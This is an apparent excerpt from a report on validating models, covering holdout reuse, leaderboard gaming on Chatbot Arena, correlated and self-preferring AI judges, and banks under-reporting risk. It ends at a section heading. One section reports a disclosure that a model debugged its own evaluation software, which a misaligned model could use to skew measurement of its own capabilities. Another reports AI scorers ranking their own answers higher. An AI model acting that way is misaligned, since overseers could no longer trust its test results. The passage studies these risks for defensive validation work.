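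Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing holdout data can make a worthless classifier look accurate, even under a procedure that many analysts would call careful. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables and a label, all of it random noise. Their imaginary analyst finds variables that correlate with the label in the training data, then discards any whose correlation in the holdout is weak or has the opposite sign. She builds a classifier from the 500 strongest remaining variables and measures its accuracy on the same holdout. It scores over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score is inflated because she had already used the holdout to choose the variables. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the parts of a dataset used for training and testing, would not have prevented the error.

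### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

An obvious remedy is to use each test set once and then collect another, which is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" instead. The analyst can do as she likes with the training data but reaches the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. Each time she wants to check a result, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the program does the following:

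1. It computes the result on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, she has overfitted. The program returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

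In the experiment with random data, the threshold was four percentage points. The analyst's classifier no longer fitted the holdout, and the program reported the classifier's accuracy to within about four points. In another experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and she still found a good classifier.

The method works because its answers reveal very little about any individual holdout record. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But for 100 checks, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the proof requires more than five million holdout records, even with a budget that allows only one check to reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's constants for direct use. In their own experiments they used looser settings, which worked,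 but the proof does not cover them.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a leaderboard. It shows a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the assistant's best score is 80% and the margin is one point. A version that scores 80.6% gets "80%", and one that scores 81.4% gets "81%". The displayed score can rise at most about 100 times however many versions the developers submit, so they cannot collect the hundreds of small hints that the majority-vote attack needs. The maximum error grows only with the cube root of $\log(kn)/n$, where $k$ is the number of versions submitted and $n$ is the number of test examples.

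Margins are hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old. They tested it against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels. Its scores showed only a small bias, while scores from the rules used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, quickly became inaccurate. They then recomputed the leaderboard of the photograph competition, with its 1,785 usable submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but it is weak evidence that they need it, because that competition had little overfitting.

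The Ladder requires the evaluator to identify who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The evaluator would therefore need to watch a vendor with ten teams that each submit separately. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that protects each rank on the leaderboard instead of each contestant's best score.

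Both methods also withhold the information developers most want. If a new version of the assistant does worse on overdraft questions, the Ladder repeats last week's score, which doesn't help developers fix the problem, so they need their own data for diagnosis. Validators who show developers a failed question should treat it as development data from then on, which is one reason to keep replacing the cases in a regression test.

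### Re-tests of ImageNet and Kaggle models

Two 2019 studies looked for the damage that this theory predicts and found very little. One of them, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), examined CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had tested their models for almost ten years, often tuning them directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions.

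Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model on the old test set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Ten years of overfitting doesn't seem to explain the drop. The newest models came after the most tuning, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests.

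Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. They had shown candidate photographs to several workers and asked which ones matched a label, as was done for the original ImageNet. This let them assemble new test sets from photographs with different levels of agreement among the workers. The labels were correct in all three sets below.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
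|---|---|---|
| To match agreement in the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by 14 points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out overfitting that lowered all models' accuracy by about the same amount, because the new images also differed from the old ones in difficulty.

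Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided that problem in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. Since both parts come from the same source, the gap between the two scores is a good measure of overfitting. In competitions scored by accuracy, the gap was typically under one percentage point, even among the best entries. The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets or splits that were not random. One used brain recordings from seven people and put different people in each part. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that limiting the reuse of test data may not make results any more reliable.

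One plausible reason for this resilience is that competing models tend to share errors, which limits the gain from selecting among them. Another, which Blum and Hardt point out, is that researchers who use a test only to see whether their latest model is clearly better than the last are already more or less following the Ladder.

These results should make validators less worried about a large test set that developers can query for a score but cannot read. They do little to justify giving up a private test, because every competition had one. Contestants knew that it would decide the prize, so they had good reason not to chase small gains on the public test. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), which found little overfitting in six contests, suggests that contestants may also have realised from a falling leaderboard score that they were overfitting their own data. A developer whose visible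 test is also the final test has neither that incentive nor that signal. The results are also less reassuring for small tests, and a lender may have only 250 marked questions. The studies have little bearing on contamination, because Kaggle withheld the test labels, while a language model may have been trained on the questions and answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues mainly studied how providers choose which results to publish. They collected records of about two million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some providers could enter several unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the one they liked. From votes collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 of these unreleased models from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from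 Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

To test how much this practice could affect scores, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

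LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, and so showed nothing unusual. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a provider can exploit such chance differences by publishing the higher score.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures cannot both be right, since more variants should mean a larger gain. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

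The calculation for the 100 assistants gives a rough check. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants should score about 20 points too high. That is much less than 100 points, but the identical copies were only 17 points apart, and four models scored between them. Both parties have an interest in the answer, since most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

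LMArena's strongest argument is that voting continues after a release, so luck affects a model's score less over time. Its May 2025 policy allows any provider to test several variants, and if more than 10 ran in parallel, it marks the published score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Measuring the winner again is the right remedy, but the policy could apply it more fully. The best of 10 equal variants gains about three-quarters as much from luck as the best of 27, yet its score isn't marked provisional. If LMArena also pools the earlier votes with the new ones, a model with 3,000 earlier votes and 2,000 new ones still keeps about 60% of its initial gain from luck.

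### Why a holdout cannot replace a back-test

Suppose the lender sets aside a random fifth of its past loans, nobody uses them during development, and the finished scorecard predicts their defaults well. The FDIC would still treat that result as part of model development, not as a back-test.

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a model's old and new test scores into three parts: the effect of adapting the model to the old test, the effect of a change in the population, and sampling error. Sealing a holdout removes the effect of adaptation but not the effect of a population change, because the holdout comes from the same years as the training data. In the 2019 studies, differences between datasets lowered scores far more than test reuse did, even though Recht and colleagues were trying to reproduce the old data exactly. A lender can expect larger differences from one year to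 the next.

A lender might build the scorecard from loans made between 2021 and 2023, then make 2,000 more loans with an average predicted default probability of 5%. It should expect about 100 defaults and, if borrowers default independently, between 81 and 119 in 95% of cases. If 150 borrowers default, the FDIC wants validators to find out whether the model omits something important or uses the wrong form of relationship, or whether the excess is due to chance. A holdout from 2021 to 2023 could not have shown this excess because it contains none of the later loans.

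The range of 81 to 119 is too narrow in practice because a recession affects many borrowers at once, so their defaults are correlated. A sample of 2,000 loans from a single bad year is closer to one observation of the economy than to 2,000. Validators therefore need data from several periods before they can say much about how a scorecard performs in bad times.

Using a later period also keeps evaluation data from developers very effectively, because they cannot train on defaults that have not happened yet. The period must begin after they have finished the model. Older data that they did not use can technically meet the FDIC's definition even if they remember what happened. Developers can also rerun a back-test on past data until they like the result, which is another form of selection. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this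 well-known problem in trading strategies, including a proposal to raise the usual t-statistic threshold for a new predictor of returns from 2 to 3. Among 100 worthless predictors, about five would pass at 2, while at 3 there is only about a one-in-four chance that any would.

A compromise is to hold out the most recent data instead of a random sample. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* reports that contestants in all six contests did this successfully, with a holdout as long as the period they had to forecast. The lender could build its scorecard on loans from 2021 and 2022 and test it on those from 2023. This would show how well the scorecard performs on loans from the following year, though 2023 may not resemble the years to come.

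A model that predicts default within a year needs at least a year of new data, so the lender has to approve its first scorecard based on holdouts and past periods. The FDIC suggests early-warning measures for the months after release, such as the number of borrowers who miss their first payments, but it does not accept these as substitutes for a full back-test either. The assistant can be tested on new data sooner. Validators can freeze a version on Friday and test it the following week on questions that customers had not yet asked when it was frozen, if someone has time to mark the answers.

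## Why evaluation code and scorers must be separate from the model's own

Keeping test data away from developers does little good if validators run it through the developers' code. A test that uses the model's own code to work out the right answer repeats the model's mistakes and passes, which is the simplest kind of common-mode error. AI models can also share mistakes without sharing code, so an AI scorer may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

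### A boundary error in the scorecard

Ahmadi Achachlouei's synthetic scorecard has a boundary fault that puts a utilisation of exactly 0.8 in the wrong bin. A programmer could cause it by typing "greater than 0.8" instead of "at least 0.8". The fault is small enough to follow through each kind of test.

| For a utilisation of exactly 0.8 | Specification | Deployed code |
|---|---|---|
| Bin | Top | Middle |
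| Weight of evidence | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| $z$ | −1.68 | −2.08 |
| Probability of default | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| Score | 535.6 | 547.1 |
| Decision (approve at 550) | Decline | Decline |

Suppose the lender's validator saves time by importing the deployed binning function into her test. Her expected score for this borrower is then also 547.1, and she finds no difference however many borrowers she tries. If she writes her own function, she still has to compare the scores, not just the decisions, and include a borrower at exactly 0.8.

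The error changes no decision here because the scorecard has only one input. In a scorecard with a dozen inputs, borrowers at the boundary whose correct scores lay between about 539 and 550 would get loans the lender meant to refuse. There could be many such borrowers if the lender rounds utilisation to whole percentages.

Ahmadi Achachlouei's current tests run 40 inputs through two implementations. The inputs include each boundary, the nearest numbers on either side that a computer can represent, and every kind of missing or invalid value. The reference implementation uses decimal arithmetic. The deployed one uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits, so a utilisation just below 0.8 can round up to 0.8 and fall into another bin. A version with this kind of fault passed an earlier test plan but fails on seven of the 40 inputs.

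Separate code can still be useless if the test does not run properly. An earlier version of the test software never executed the deployed scorecard, so every comparison passed. It also silently repaired a case file that someone had tampered with, yet it passed all 41 of its own checks. Validators therefore need to check the test software by introducing a known fault and confirming that the result changes. Ahmadi Achachlouei recreated the software's past defects in 16 altered copies, and the current checks reject them all. Three of the copies passed until new checks targeted them, so rejecting all 16 is little evidence that the checks would catch defects nobody has thought of.

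### Five programs for the same calculation

Yin and colleagues measured how much results can vary between separate implementations. They ran 15 investment strategies through five backtesting engines, which are programs that replay a strategy on past prices. They wrote one engine themselves and used open-source libraries for the other four. Every engine received the same trading rules, cost rates and 2020 to 2024 prices for 180 large American companies. The researchers divided the companies into 30 groups of six and ran each strategy on every group.

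When trading was free, all five engines gave identical returns. With trading costs, they differed by less than 0.5% for most strategies and by up to 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month at double the usual cost. Some engines recorded the portfolio's starting value before paying for the first purchases and others afterwards, a difference in convention that accounted for 0.18%. The choice of engine never turned a profitable strategy into an unprofitable one.

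Yin and colleagues equate the 3.71% with $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That is too high, because the 3.71% is a relative difference between total returns over five years. By another of their measures, the engines' total returns for that strategy differed by up to 1.04 percentage points, or about $10 million over the whole period.

The seven defects they found in three engines during preparation are more worrying than this spread. Backtrader, a widely used library, divides the commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a default setting, so a cost of 0.18% becomes 0.0018%. It also rejected purchases if the sales that would pay for them came later in the queue. On the strategy with free trading, its result differed from the others by 97% before repairs and by exactly zero afterward. That strategy had no commissions, so the queue must have caused the gap. Another engine,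 NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error.

The five engines agreed exactly only after Yin and colleagues had repaired Backtrader and excluded three engines that they could not use or bring into line, so the study doesn't show how often engines agree as supplied. It does show that comparing engines finds faults that a user of one engine would probably miss, because Backtrader's results looked plausible on their own. Yin and colleagues recommend checking against at least two other engines, since different pairs disagreed about different strategies. Even then, a disagreement doesn't show which engine is wrong. Yin and colleagues used their own engine as the reference, and it is correct only by their own specification.

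### Programs that fail together

A long-standing objection to this approach is that separate programmers make the same mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

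Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they trusted.

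The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same case is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j).$$

If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, more than one would have failed in about 126 of a million test cases. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

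Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson said the specification was not to blame, since they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. The programs that failed together often came from different universities.

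These results undermine claims of extreme reliability that depend on multiplying failure rates together, but they are much less damaging to a validator who wants to find faults. Calculated from the published counts, when one program failed a test, another program chosen at random also failed it only 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures had been independent. One poor program caused half of all the failures, but even without it the figure is at most 4%. Comparing a faulty program with a second one would therefore have exposed at least 96% of its failures on average. Some pairs were much worse. In one pair, every failure that the straight-line mistake caused in one program also occurred in the other.

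The main lesson for validators is that agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Knight and Leveson were particularly concerned about proposals to test safety-critical software by running two versions and assuming that any output both produced was correct. They limited their conclusion to the one small program they studied and did not know whether it applied to others.

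*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages to write 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. More than half of these never failed, but the others failed in very similar ways. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against an expected 115. The programs that failed can be grouped into 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Many of these 121 pairs came from different companies' agents. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

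Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, they achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. A lender that asks one AI model to write its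 scorecard in Python and the test in Rust therefore gains less independence than it may think.

### What developers and validators can share

Developers and validators have to share whatever defines the question, or they will measure different things, but they should separately build whatever calculates or judges the answer. The lender might divide these as follows.

| Component | Share it? | Main precaution |
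|---|---|---|
| Finished model and settings | Yes | Confirm that the tested copy is the one in use |
| Written specification | Yes | Ask a loan officer to work some cases by hand |
| Raw records | Yes, if developers have not used the test cases | Compare a sample with the original loan files |
| Standard mathematical libraries | Usually | Check a few results with another library |
| Code for cleaning data and sorting it into bins | No | Write it again from the specification |
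| Expected answers | No | Do not generate them with the model under test |
| Scorer and comparison code | No | Introduce faults and see whether the test fails |

Any component that the evaluation code shares with the model's own code needs an outside check. Knight and Leveson gave all the students one function for comparing numbers so that rounding would not cause false alarms. When Ron and colleagues reused it, its tolerance caused two ways of measuring an angle, equivalent in exact arithmetic, to give different results. Knight and Leveson also gave each program a different set of 200 entry tests, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of every program.

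A test of the customer assistant can share the assistant's mistakes in less obvious ways. For example, it might check whether the passages the assistant retrieved support its answer. If the search finds last year's list of overdraft fees and the assistant quotes a fee from it, the test passes even if the fee has since changed. To catch this error, the validator needs to look up the current fee without using the assistant's search.

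### AI scorers and their own answers

An AI scorer with separate code can still favour a related model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

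All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers only 0.97 places higher than the others did, but the others already ranked them at about 2.0, which left little room for a larger effect. In simulated conversations with patients, the average effect was about half as large.

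Obvious safeguards did little to reduce the models' preference for their own answers. Removing the detailed marking criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names can't be much protection. Scores could also conceal the preference. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other models gave them, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers.

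Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the comparison is among AI models rather than against an expert standard. A model might sometimes rank its own answer correctly, but all eight cannot be right, because ranks from one to eight must average 4.5 and the models' ranks for themselves averaged about 3.4.

Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges still chose answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than judges from other families chose those same answers. The usual measure, which checks whether judges choose their own family's answers more often than other answers, would have missed this bias in the Yi family. Yi judges chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time,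 but those answers were weak, and judges from other families chose them only 42.1% of the time.

Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Each judge assigned roughly twice the probability per word fragment to text from its own model family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim it is causal.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for answers by any of three models, with differences of less than 0.04 standard deviations. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports self-preference in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. The lender therefore cannot assume that one correction works for all scorers. It has to measure the bias of the scorer it uses, on its own kind of question.

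### Errors that scorers share

Even a scorer that doesn't favor related models may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. Buying a more accurate scorer from a different vendor may therefore provide less independence than expected.

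A small example shows how this raises test results. Suppose the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. The scorer marks an answer as right if it matches its own, and it is itself wrong on 100 questions, 80 of which the assistant also gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80, the scorer accepts 48 wrong answers. It also rejects 20 right ones, because it is wrong about those questions itself. The assistant's measured accuracy is

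$$\frac{800 - 20 + 48}{1000} = 82.8\%,$$

instead of 80%. The total looks nearly right, but the scorer has hidden almost a quarter of the assistant's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on real data, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. Keeping the scorer's own model out of the comparison is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

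Adding another AI scorer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper model that chooses among permitted marks and writes no explanation. In the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human mark, the language models gave the same mark as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single scorer.

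Some of those errors may be in the human marks. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels or unwritten marking habits could also make AI scorers agree with each other more than with people. A lender should therefore have staff who know its policies do the marking, and record where they disagree.

From a random sample of answers that people have marked, the lender can measure two rates: the share of right answers that the scorer passes, $s$, and the share of wrong answers that it passes, $f$. If the scorer passes a share $p$ of all answers, the true accuracy is

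$$A = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 82.8%, $s$ is 780 out of 800, or 97.5%, and $f$ is 48 out of 200, or 24%, so the formula returns the correct accuracy of 80%. A sample of only 200 answers would contain about 40 wrong ones, so the estimate of $f$ could easily be seven points too high or too low. The corrected accuracy would then range from about 78% to 82%. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of model and judge separately, so the lender must repeat the calibration when it changes either. The correction recovers only the overall accuracy, so the 48 wrong answers that the judge accepted stay hidden unless a person happens to mark them.

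### Evaluation code written by AI

AI developers have begun to use their models to build the tests those models take. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* is a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. It highlights Anthropic's disclosure that, under time pressure, the company had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. Anthropic also acknowledged in the card that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities.

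A model could also damage the test without meaning to. If it misunderstood the task when answering the questions, it may misunderstand it again when repairing the scorer, and accept its own mistake. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from models that write critical code does not cover this problem because it expressly excludes "honest mistakes". *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises a similar concern about Opus 4.8, a later model. Most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that this does not show the model is unsafe.

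Ahmadi Achachlouei's own test software has this problem to some degree. Claude Opus 5.5 generated parts of it, including some of the scoring, and ChatGPT wrote additional audit scripts. If someone later uses the software to test a Claude model, code written by Claude will help score that model. Automated checks cannot remove every weakness of this kind. When Ahmadi Achachlouei hid three reworded answer clues in the case files, all 64 of the software's checks still passed.

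### Crediting an AI validator

A lender that uses an AI agent as a validator needs to know whether the agent finds anything that ordinary tests miss. Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol first runs a fixed set of tests without a language model, then adds an agent for one task. A fault counts as the agent's detection only if the fixed tests did not report it. The agent's explanations of known faults may still save staff time, which the protocol counts separately.

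The protocol also penalises unnecessary requests, acceptance of developers' false statements, and false alarms about harmless differences. A missing or invalid answer counts as missing every fault in that case. Two independent validators mark the agent's output before anyone edits it.

To see whether these rules work, Ahmadi Achachlouei applied them to five simple scripts on six versions of the scorecard. The versions contained five faults, and the fixed tests had already reported three of them.

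| Script | All faults reported | Faults beyond the fixed tests | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the fixed tests | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 possible false alarms |
| Accepts developers' statements | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false statements accepted |

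Under a simple count, each of the four bad scripts would get credit for finding 60% of the faults, although none had found anything new. Between rounds, the lender adds a fixed test for each fault the agent found that such a test could catch. The agent gets credit for the discovery once and must find something else in the next round.

An agent that finds nothing new can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. If it costs a fixed amount $C$, plus $c$ for each of $N$ validations, and staff cost $r$ an hour, it must save more than

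$$h^* = \frac{C/N + c}{r}$$

hours per validation. With a fixed cost of $100,000, another $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, it must save 67 hours on each of 10 validations, or 14 hours on each of 50. These savings must include the time that people spend checking and correcting its work.

Nobody has yet tested an AI agent with this protocol. The scripts show only that the scoring rules can tell apart behaviours that Ahmadi Achachlouei designed to differ. The planned pilot would give one agent two versions of each of 12 unpublished cases. Even if the agent made no serious error in any of the 12, its true error rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent cases without an error.

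## Whether validators must be separate people with separate pay

Even with sealed data and separate code, somebody has to decide which tests to run, which odd results to pursue and how bluntly to describe them. The argument for giving this job to separate people with separate pay has three premises: people who gain from a good result tend to bias it, changing who chooses and pays the evaluator reduces that bias, and the improvement is worth the loss of knowledge, speed and access. The evidence for the first premise is good, and one strong experiment supports the second by showing that changing evaluators' terms can help. Whether the third holds depends on the model being validated.

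### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A widely used set of definitions comes from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divides independence into three kinds:

- **Technical independence** means that validators took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a tool, they first check it for errors that could hide faults in the product.
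- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation is responsible for validation. It chooses what to test, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and to the managers of the whole project at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence** means that the development organisation does not control the validation budget, so it can't take the money when the project runs late.

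The annex then grades five common arrangements.

| Form | Who validates | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
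| Internal | Other staff of the development organisation | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Development staff who attend the developers' own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, which covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. NASA's *IV&V Overview* still divides independence into the same three kinds.

How independent validators are depends partly on who is judging. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) concludes that internal validators who report to different managers from the developers still lack true managerial and financial independence, at least from the customer's perspective. Similarly, a lender's board may consider its validation department independent, while a bank supervisor sees a company checking its own work.

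The two documents also differ on the modified form. IEEE considers it financially independent because the validators have a separate budget. The National Research Council stresses that the validators' direction and funding come from the same organisation as the developers'. The same ambiguity arises when an AI company sets aside money for outside testing, because its developers can't spend the money but the company decides whether to provide any the following year.

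### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks are a good place to look for bias because regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and a bank that reports less risk needs less capital. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and it is expensive to raise when a bank is in trouble.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared banks' reported value at risk (VaR) with their later trading losses, using 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. At 99% confidence, a bank's losses should exceed its VaR about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was 0.54, so the models looked sound overall. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these breaches in the following quarter, after controlling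 for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once.

An innocent explanation is that some banks had poor models, and the 2007–2009 crisis exposed those models while destroying capital. Breaches averaged 1.52 a quarter in those years, compared with 0.09 before and 0.15 after. Begley and colleagues used a regulatory threshold to separate the two explanations. A bank with five breaches in a year moves from a "green" zone to a "yellow" one, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement but has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. It would be odd for model quality to change sharply at exactly that point, though a bank with five recent breaches may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four.

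The bias varied over time. In the calm years, breaches were so rare that banks must have been overstating their risk, perhaps because they had capital to spare. The stake seems to matter most when a bank is short of capital, which is also when an accurate figure is most useful.

The penalty for getting caught can be surprisingly small. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. The basic requirement is three times VaR, or $300 million. If the bank reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. Assume that it understates its daily VaR by the same fifth and that its gains and losses follow a normal distribution. It will then breach its VaR on about 3.1% of days, or eight times in a 250-day year. Under the Basel rules of that period, eight breaches raised the multiplier to 3.75, and

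$$3.75 \times 80 = 300.$$

A bank that misreports its risk has a lower capital requirement for a while, then ends up with the one it would have faced if it had been honest. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) similarly concludes from hand-collected data on how banks revised their risk models that the penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve the models and did not deter misreporting.

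Large loans provide a second test, because several banks often share one and each estimates the borrower's probability of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used regulators' records of 14,870 such loans, with estimates from 15 banks. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was as much as one percentage point. On a typical loan, a gap of that size could change the amount that counts towards the capital requirement by about a third.

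Plosser and Santos give three reasons to doubt that low-capital banks hold less capital just because they sincerely think their loans are safe. The pattern remains when they compare each bank with itself over time. It is strongest for large loans, risky loans and loans to private companies, where a bank gains most from a low estimate or outsiders find it hardest to check. Low-capital banks' estimates also explain the interest rates they charge less well, which suggests that they set prices using something other than the figures they gave regulators. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), keeps these findings. The study can't show which bank was right about a borrower, because it compares estimates with each other rather than with defaults.

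Both studies concern the interests of a bank as a whole. A validator in a separate department still works for the bank and may share its interest in a low figure. The evidence therefore supports checks from outside the bank more strongly than it supports putting validators in a separate department.

### The Epic sepsis model

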